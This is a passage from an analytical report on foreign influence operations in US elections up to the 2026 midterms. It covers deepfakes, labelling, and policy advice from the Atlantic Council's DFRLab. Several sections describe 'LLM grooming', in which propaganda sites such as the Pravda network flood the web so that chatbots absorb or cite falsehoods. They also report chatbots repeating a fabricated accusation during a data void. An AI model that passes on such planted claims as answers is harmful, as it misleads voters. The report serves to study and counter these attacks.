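Much of what followed used similar tactics at lower cost. During Canada's 2025 election, AI-made YouTube channels added to the supply of political video but had to compete for viewers like any other channel. Russia has kept impersonating news outlets, and NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports an 850% rise in the practice in one year.

An Iranian operation in 2026 went a little further. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts OpenAI's finding that the operators had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized outlets around the world. These outlets already had readers, so the operation didn't have to build an audience. A Russian operation in 2020 used a similar method but relied on real freelance journalists, some of them American,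 who didn't know whom they were writing for.

The main change is that AI has become a way of delivering propaganda as well as making it. Chatbots draw on their training text and often on web pages they look up when someone asks a question, so a page that almost nobody visits can still reach the public if a chatbot finds it and repeats it. Researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for filling the web with propaganda so that chatbots absorb or cite it. The usual example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites posing as news outlets. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had promoted, and they repeated the falsehoods about a third of the time, according to infoDOCKET's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network had 150 sites then and has nearly 300 now, as Decode39's *Claude’s propaganda blind spot and the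 fake Meloni quotes* reports.

NewsGuard chose stories it already knew to be Russian fabrications, so the one-third figure is a failure rate on hard questions and far above what an ordinary user would meet. The problem also predates 2025. In June 2024, five months before the presidential vote, NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated stories from the fake local news sites of John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Moscow, in 32% of its tests, according to Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024). One of those stories described a nonexistent wiretap at Trump's Mar-a-Lago home. Chatbots could therefore already pass Russian fabrications to users during the 2024 campaign, and the counts of viral deepfakes could not have detected this.

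Chatbots have since become better at handling claims that journalists have already debunked. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes asking several of them why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All of them pointed out that the question's premise was false.

### The Talarico video

A new claim is harder for them. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a supposed former student accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexual abuse. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account. The network analysis company Graphika linked the video to Storm-1516 and judged it very likely a deepfake. The method was almost identical to the one used against Walz, including the use of a real person's identity. Lead Stories'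 *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reports that the real former student, Zyon Lewis, told fact-checkers he was not the man in the video.

Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. This time, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results, although the sources it cited didn't mention the matter. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt, a former director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, attributes the failure to a data void, since for some hours the web contained the accusation but no authoritative rebuttal. There was no such void for NPR's question about the monastery.

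Brandt argues that a false claim carries more authority as a chatbot's answer than as a stranger's post. She also doubts that Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots, and thinks it may simply have benefited from them. Search engines had a similar weakness in the 2010s, when they returned Kremlin outlets on subjects that few reliable sources covered. But search engines showed links whose origins a reader could judge, while the chatbots gave the accusation directly as an answer. It is unknown how many Texans received the false answer.

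### Early reviews of the 2026 midterms

Early reviews deal more with how voters used AI than with whether it changed the results. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarises research that specialists presented at a meeting a few days before the vote. Only 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the election. People who ask chatbots about politics mostly want facts, such as the date of the vote. They seldom ask whom to support, which is somewhat reassuring given the persuasion experiments.

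Kevin Greene of Princeton University checked answers from chatbots and AI overviews about when, where and how to vote and who was eligible, and found accuracy of about 92 to 95% in most cases. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. If 8% of the adults in a town of 1,000 adults each asked a chatbot one such question, between four and six of those 80 people would get a wrong answer, even without a foreign operation. The true number may be higher, because Google also shows AI overviews to people who didn't choose to consult a chatbot and may not count themselves among the 8%.

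None of this measures votes. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the federal government was working less closely with states and companies before the midterms, so researchers may also find it harder to establish what foreign operators did in 2026 than in 2024. Almost half of the accusations in the lab's first 2024 count came from federal bodies, so a shorter list for 2026 could simply mean that fewer officials were looking or publishing what they found.

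## What should governments and platforms do, and how has that advice fared?

Graham Brookie's own advice on elections is brief and dates mostly from the weeks before the 2024 vote. He thinks governments should tell the public about foreign operations early and act against the people who run them. On PBS, he said US intelligence agencies had done "a particularly good job" by publishing assessments 90, 60 and 30 days before the election.

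On 4 September 2024, US authorities moved against several Russian operations. The Justice Department seized web domains and charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The Treasury imposed sanctions, and the State Department offered rewards for information. In the Atlantic Council's *The US just accused Russia of meddling in the 2024 election*, Brookie wrote that this showed "exposure is not enough" and that the government needed "an array of actions" to respond well and "stay above the partisan fray". In their explainer for DFRLab, he and Dina Sadek added that the charges set out specific crimes, as opposed to "an amorphous effort to influence Americans". A charge of money laundering is harder to dismiss as campaign politics because a court can test it.

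His other policy writing is more general. In May 2024 he introduced the Atlantic Council's *International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024), an annotated reading of a new State Department strategy. He praised the department for working with allies and for being "proactively for something" instead of listing grievances, but he didn't discuss elections. DFRLab also lists the Atlantic Council's *Democrats just swept the US midterms* (2026) among his recent work. It collects expert reactions to what the results meant for energy, the economy and foreign policy.

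Jackson and Conroy ended their study of expert opinion with detailed recommendations for governments, companies and the public. These are the lab's published advice, and Brookie's own statements address only a small part of what they cover.

### Regulating the conduct and not the tool

Jackson and Conroy take from a University of North Carolina report the principle that many problems call for rules against the harmful behaviour, not against the AI used to carry it out. Following that principle, their main request to Congress is for a federal law against voter suppression, because the Voting Rights Act of 1965 has not ended the practice and state laws are a patchwork. Such a law would also avoid difficult questions about AI and content moderation. Someone who lied to voters about the date of an election would break it whether they used a cloned voice, their own voice or a printed leaflet.

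Jackson and Conroy supported the principle with the example of the New Hampshire robocall. Two days before the state's primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told them to save their vote for November. Jackson and Conroy pointed out that authorities were pursuing the case under older laws on robocalls and voter suppression, and concluded that the incident required no new law on AI electioneering.

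In September 2024 the Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for disguising the number they came from, under a caller ID law that doesn't mention AI. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, settled for $1 million. New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025. Kramer admitted arranging the calls and said he had wanted to warn people about AI. His defence also argued that the suppression law didn't apply because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned the primary, making it a straw poll.

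The acquittal is awkward for Jackson and Conroy, but it is a weak argument for an AI law. The straw-poll defence did not depend on how Kramer made the voice, and a suppression law that expressly covered unsanctioned primaries would have defeated it. The fine is better evidence for their principle, though the technology did cause some legal doubt, and in February 2024 the Commission had to rule that an AI voice counts as "artificial" under the 1991 robocall law.

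The Federal Election Commission reasoned similarly that September. It declined to write a special rule for AI in campaign material and said its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. Congress still does not seem to have passed the suppression law the lab wanted.

Another of the lab's requests fared better. Jackson and Conroy asked legislators to prioritise threats against women and marginalised groups, including faked sexual images of candidates. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are genuine or made with AI, and it requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Although Congress had deepfakes in mind, the law still punishes the act of publication.

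### Labels on political advertising

The lab also wanted regulators to decide when political advertisements must disclose their use of AI. It raised but did not answer the question of whether using an AI feature in Photoshop should count, or only a full deepfake. It also left open which advertisers must comply, who would enforce the rule, and how the rule could survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects political speech especially strongly.

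Even when an advertiser adds a disclosure, it may not inform viewers. The Express Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement for Ken Paxton, a Republican candidate in the Texas Senate primary, in which an AI-made version of his rival John Cornyn dances with a Democratic congresswoman. The advertisement labels some of its content as satire, in small type at the end. Few viewers would take the dance for real footage, so the weak label probably did little harm. Another video mixed real footage of Abigail Spanberger's response to Donald Trump's State of the Union address with AI-made clips of her appearing to promise "free stuff for illegals". Viewers who saw a single label on that video would know that part of it was fake, but not which sentences she had spoken.

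Jackson and Conroy asked platforms to measure how labels mislead, because people may assume that anything unlabelled is true, or that anything without a mark of authenticity is false. Suppose a platform carries 1,000 political clips, of which 100 are fake. Its detector catches 60 of the fakes and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 genuine clips. Of the 105 flagged clips, 43% are genuine. Among the 895 unflagged clips, 40 are fake, and a user who used to be wary of everything may now trust them. Whether the labels help depends on how users react to both flagged and unflagged clips, so platforms can't judge this by counting correctly labelled fakes.

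### What companies could do besides labelling

Jackson and Conroy thought it would be simpler to authenticate official messages than to detect every fake one. They proposed a common verification standard for bodies such as boards of elections, so that a voter who received a notice about a changed polling place could look for a mark of authenticity. Someone might forge the mark, and it would work only if the public knew about it, but it would make impersonation harder.

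Participants in the lab's forum also wanted companies to share tools against synthetic media, as they already do against child sexual abuse material. When one company finds an abuse image, it can share a digital fingerprint that lets others find copies. The same method would help with a deepfake that someone keeps uploading to new sites. The comparison is limited, though, because abuse images are illegal wherever they appear, while a fake of a candidate may be deceptive in one post but appear in another as part of a news report.

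The lab suggested that companies selling access to AI models write trust and safety terms, including abuse reporting, into their contracts. One interviewee thought the field was "over-indexing" on what individuals do on social media and should focus more on how companies disclose and analyse abuse. A provider can see requests that outside investigators can't, which is how OpenAI found the Iranian operators who invented seven reporters in 2026. Contracts offer little protection when people download a model and run it on their own machines, so the lab asked researchers and officials to give open-source services more attention.

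The advice about chatbots is the most dated. Jackson and Conroy considered social media the likeliest channel for AI-made content and saw chatbots partly as a way to send voters to official sources. OpenAI had already arranged for ChatGPT to direct questions about voting procedures to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials, and Google had stopped Gemini from answering questions about the 2024 election. By August 2026 millions of people were using chatbots both to find election information and to create it, according to Hendrix's (2026) introduction to *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, an interview with Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute. Two months later, Gemini repeated the false accusation against James Talarico. Sending users to an official site helps with questions about registration deadlines but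 not with accusations like this one, because election offices can't tell voters whether a candidate committed a crime.

### Preparing the public without frightening it

The lab put public education first because new laws and technical fixes were unlikely to arrive before the 2024 vote. The experts worried that careless warnings would backfire, so the lab recommended teaching people to check claims against trustworthy sources rather than inspect clips for signs of fakery or doubt everything. For example, someone who sees a video of ballots being burned would look for a statement from the county election office instead of checking the hands for extra fingers.

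Other suggestions aimed to reach voters before false stories did. In 2020 the advocacy group Common Cause told voters that "election night is not results night", so that a slow count would not look like fraud. Jackson and Conroy wanted officials and journalists to explain safeguards such as bipartisan staffing and post-election audits, with help from people their communities already trust, such as teachers and rabbis. They also proposed buying advertisements on search terms related to election fraud, so that people searching those terms would find reliable information.

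These methods suit rumours that officials can predict. They are less effective against a new accusation about a named candidate, which may go unanswered for hours. The best advice to a voter in those hours is probably to wait, which is difficult during early voting.

### Less data and fewer officials

Researchers' access to platform data has shrunk, contrary to the lab's advice. The lab asked regulators to let outsiders request data and audit harmful trends, but Meta had already closed CrowdTangle, a tool for seeing how posts spread on its platforms, in August 2024. The 2020 edition of the lab's tracker had added up engagements on Facebook, Reddit and Twitter to estimate how prominent each accusation of foreign interference became in American news. The lab could not repeat this in 2024 because CrowdTangle was gone and other platforms had restricted their data.

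As a substitute, the lab counted posts on X that combined a country term, such as "Kremlin", with a word such as "propaganda". The daily totals show when people were talking about Russian interference, but not which accusation started the conversation, and they leave out Facebook and Reddit.

The public warnings that Brookie praised also depended on staff whom the government has since cut. Between January and August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence lost more than 500 people, roughly 30% of its workforce, according to the Brennan Center. Congress let the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, close in December 2024, and the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. Experts interviewed by News From The States expected the loss of security programmes to add to the risks facing the midterms.

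The intelligence office disputed that it had become less vigilant. According to The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to election threats*, the office named two officials to coordinate the work, kept its existing procedure for notifying people about foreign interference, and told congressional aides it was committed to protecting the vote. A spokesperson said its briefings were "on par" with those of earlier election years. Keeping the procedure matters, but officials can only notify people about operations that someone has found.

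### Did the lab's partnership suppress lawful speech?

Many Republicans who supported the cuts believed that work against disinformation had become a way to police Americans' opinions. They criticized the lab for its role in the Election Integrity Partnership, which DFRLab founded in 2020 with Stanford University, the University of Washington and Graphika. The partnership tracked false and misleading claims about voting, published analyses, and reported some posts to the platforms.

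The House Homeland Security Committee (2023) held a hearing on what its Republican leaders called "censorship laundering", and the House Judiciary Committee interviewed Alex Stamos, who led Stanford's part of the project. In a staff report that November, the Judiciary Committee's majority argued that federal officials had used the partnership to get lawful posts removed or labelled, which the First Amendment forbids them to do themselves. Its evidence included a July 2020 email in which Brookie told colleagues that the partnership was set up "at the request of DHS/CISA", the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency.

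Stanford replied that the agency had not founded, funded or controlled the project, that the idea came from students, and that the platforms made their own decisions. By the partnership's count, platforms acted on 35% of the links it reported, most often by adding a label, and removed 13%. Those figures support the claim that companies were free to refuse, but they also show that the partnership's reports could affect speech that was often legal. Brookie's email makes it hard to argue that the government had no part in starting the project, but it doesn't show that officials chose which posts to report.

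Jankowicz (2025) told a House subcommittee that the accusation of censorship was a "fiction" designed to suppress speech and obstruct research. She had briefly led a disinformation board at Homeland Security and did not speak for the partnership.

In July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana barred several agencies from working with the partnership to have protected speech taken down. An appeals court struck out that part of the order two months later, noting that private groups might have free-speech rights of their own. In June 2024 the Supreme Court threw out the rest of the order in *Murthy v. Missouri* because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused their injuries, without deciding whether officials had violated the First Amendment. The ruling let agencies resume contact with platforms, and Senator Mark Warner said soon afterwards that communication was already "much better",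 according to techyes. The partnership did not return for the 2024 election, so the lab was recommending shared infrastructure just after the best-known attempt at it had ended.

### Is it wise to name foreign operations early?

Early attribution can be very useful when an operation threatens people. In October 2020, voters in several states received threatening emails that claimed to be from the Proud Boys, an American far-right group. Within the week, the US government attributed the emails to Iran, as Cable and Thiel recount in *Analysis of Wednesday's foreign election interference announcement*, a piece for the partnership. A voter who had been afraid to go to the polls then had good reason to think no local militia had sent the message. Speed also helped in 2024. Fifteen days before the election, ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) attributed the fabricated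 accusations against Tim Walz to Russia.

Public exposure has done little to deter the people responsible. Researchers and journalists began exposing Doppelganger in 2022, but it was still running when prosecutors seized its domains two years later. The German Marshall Fund's *DOJ vs. Doppelganger* concludes that American countermeasures have not deterred adversaries, who have kept refining their methods. John Herbst, a former US ambassador to Ukraine, was more hopeful in comments for the Atlantic Council. He thought the September 2024 measures would make it harder for Moscow to have an impact, though he expected it to keep trying.

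Naming an operation can also give it a larger audience. The RT employees charged that month had allegedly paid an American company, later identified as Tenet Media, to publish nearly 2,000 videos, which drew more than 16 million views on YouTube. After the indictment, six of the company's commentators posted statements distancing themselves from the scheme, and DFRLab reported that those posts drew more than 11 million views. The statements did not repeat the Kremlin's arguments, so the two figures measure different things. But the indictment drew wide attention to a little-known company, and someone running an influence operation who wants to appear powerful may welcome that attention.

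Some readers also take a warning about foreign propaganda as proof of a stolen election. Senator Warner's office had to explain in its *Interested Parties Memo on Election Security* (2026) that influence operations are different from altering ballots, counts or registrations. Suriya Jayanti, a former US cybersecurity official in Kyiv, thought the allegations against Russia were almost certainly true, but she had warned in the same Atlantic Council collection that new concerns about election integrity would probably inflame existing claims of fraud.

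Sadek and Brookie, writing for DFRLab, partly address this by calling regular exposure "a measure of resilience" but not of impact. They say measuring impact would take much more data on public opinion. A careful announcement would therefore state how far an operation had spread and whether there was any sign it had affected the voting. The measure the tracker lost with CrowdTangle would have helped researchers see whether such announcements were spreading further than was warranted.

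The case for going public is strongest when a false story is already widespread or tells people to do something dangerous. If an operation has reached only a few hundred accounts, a private report to the platform may stop it without drawing attention to it. But the House Republicans objected to private reports because the public can't see who asked for what. Investigators could partly answer that objection by publishing a full list of their reports after the election, including those the platforms rejected.
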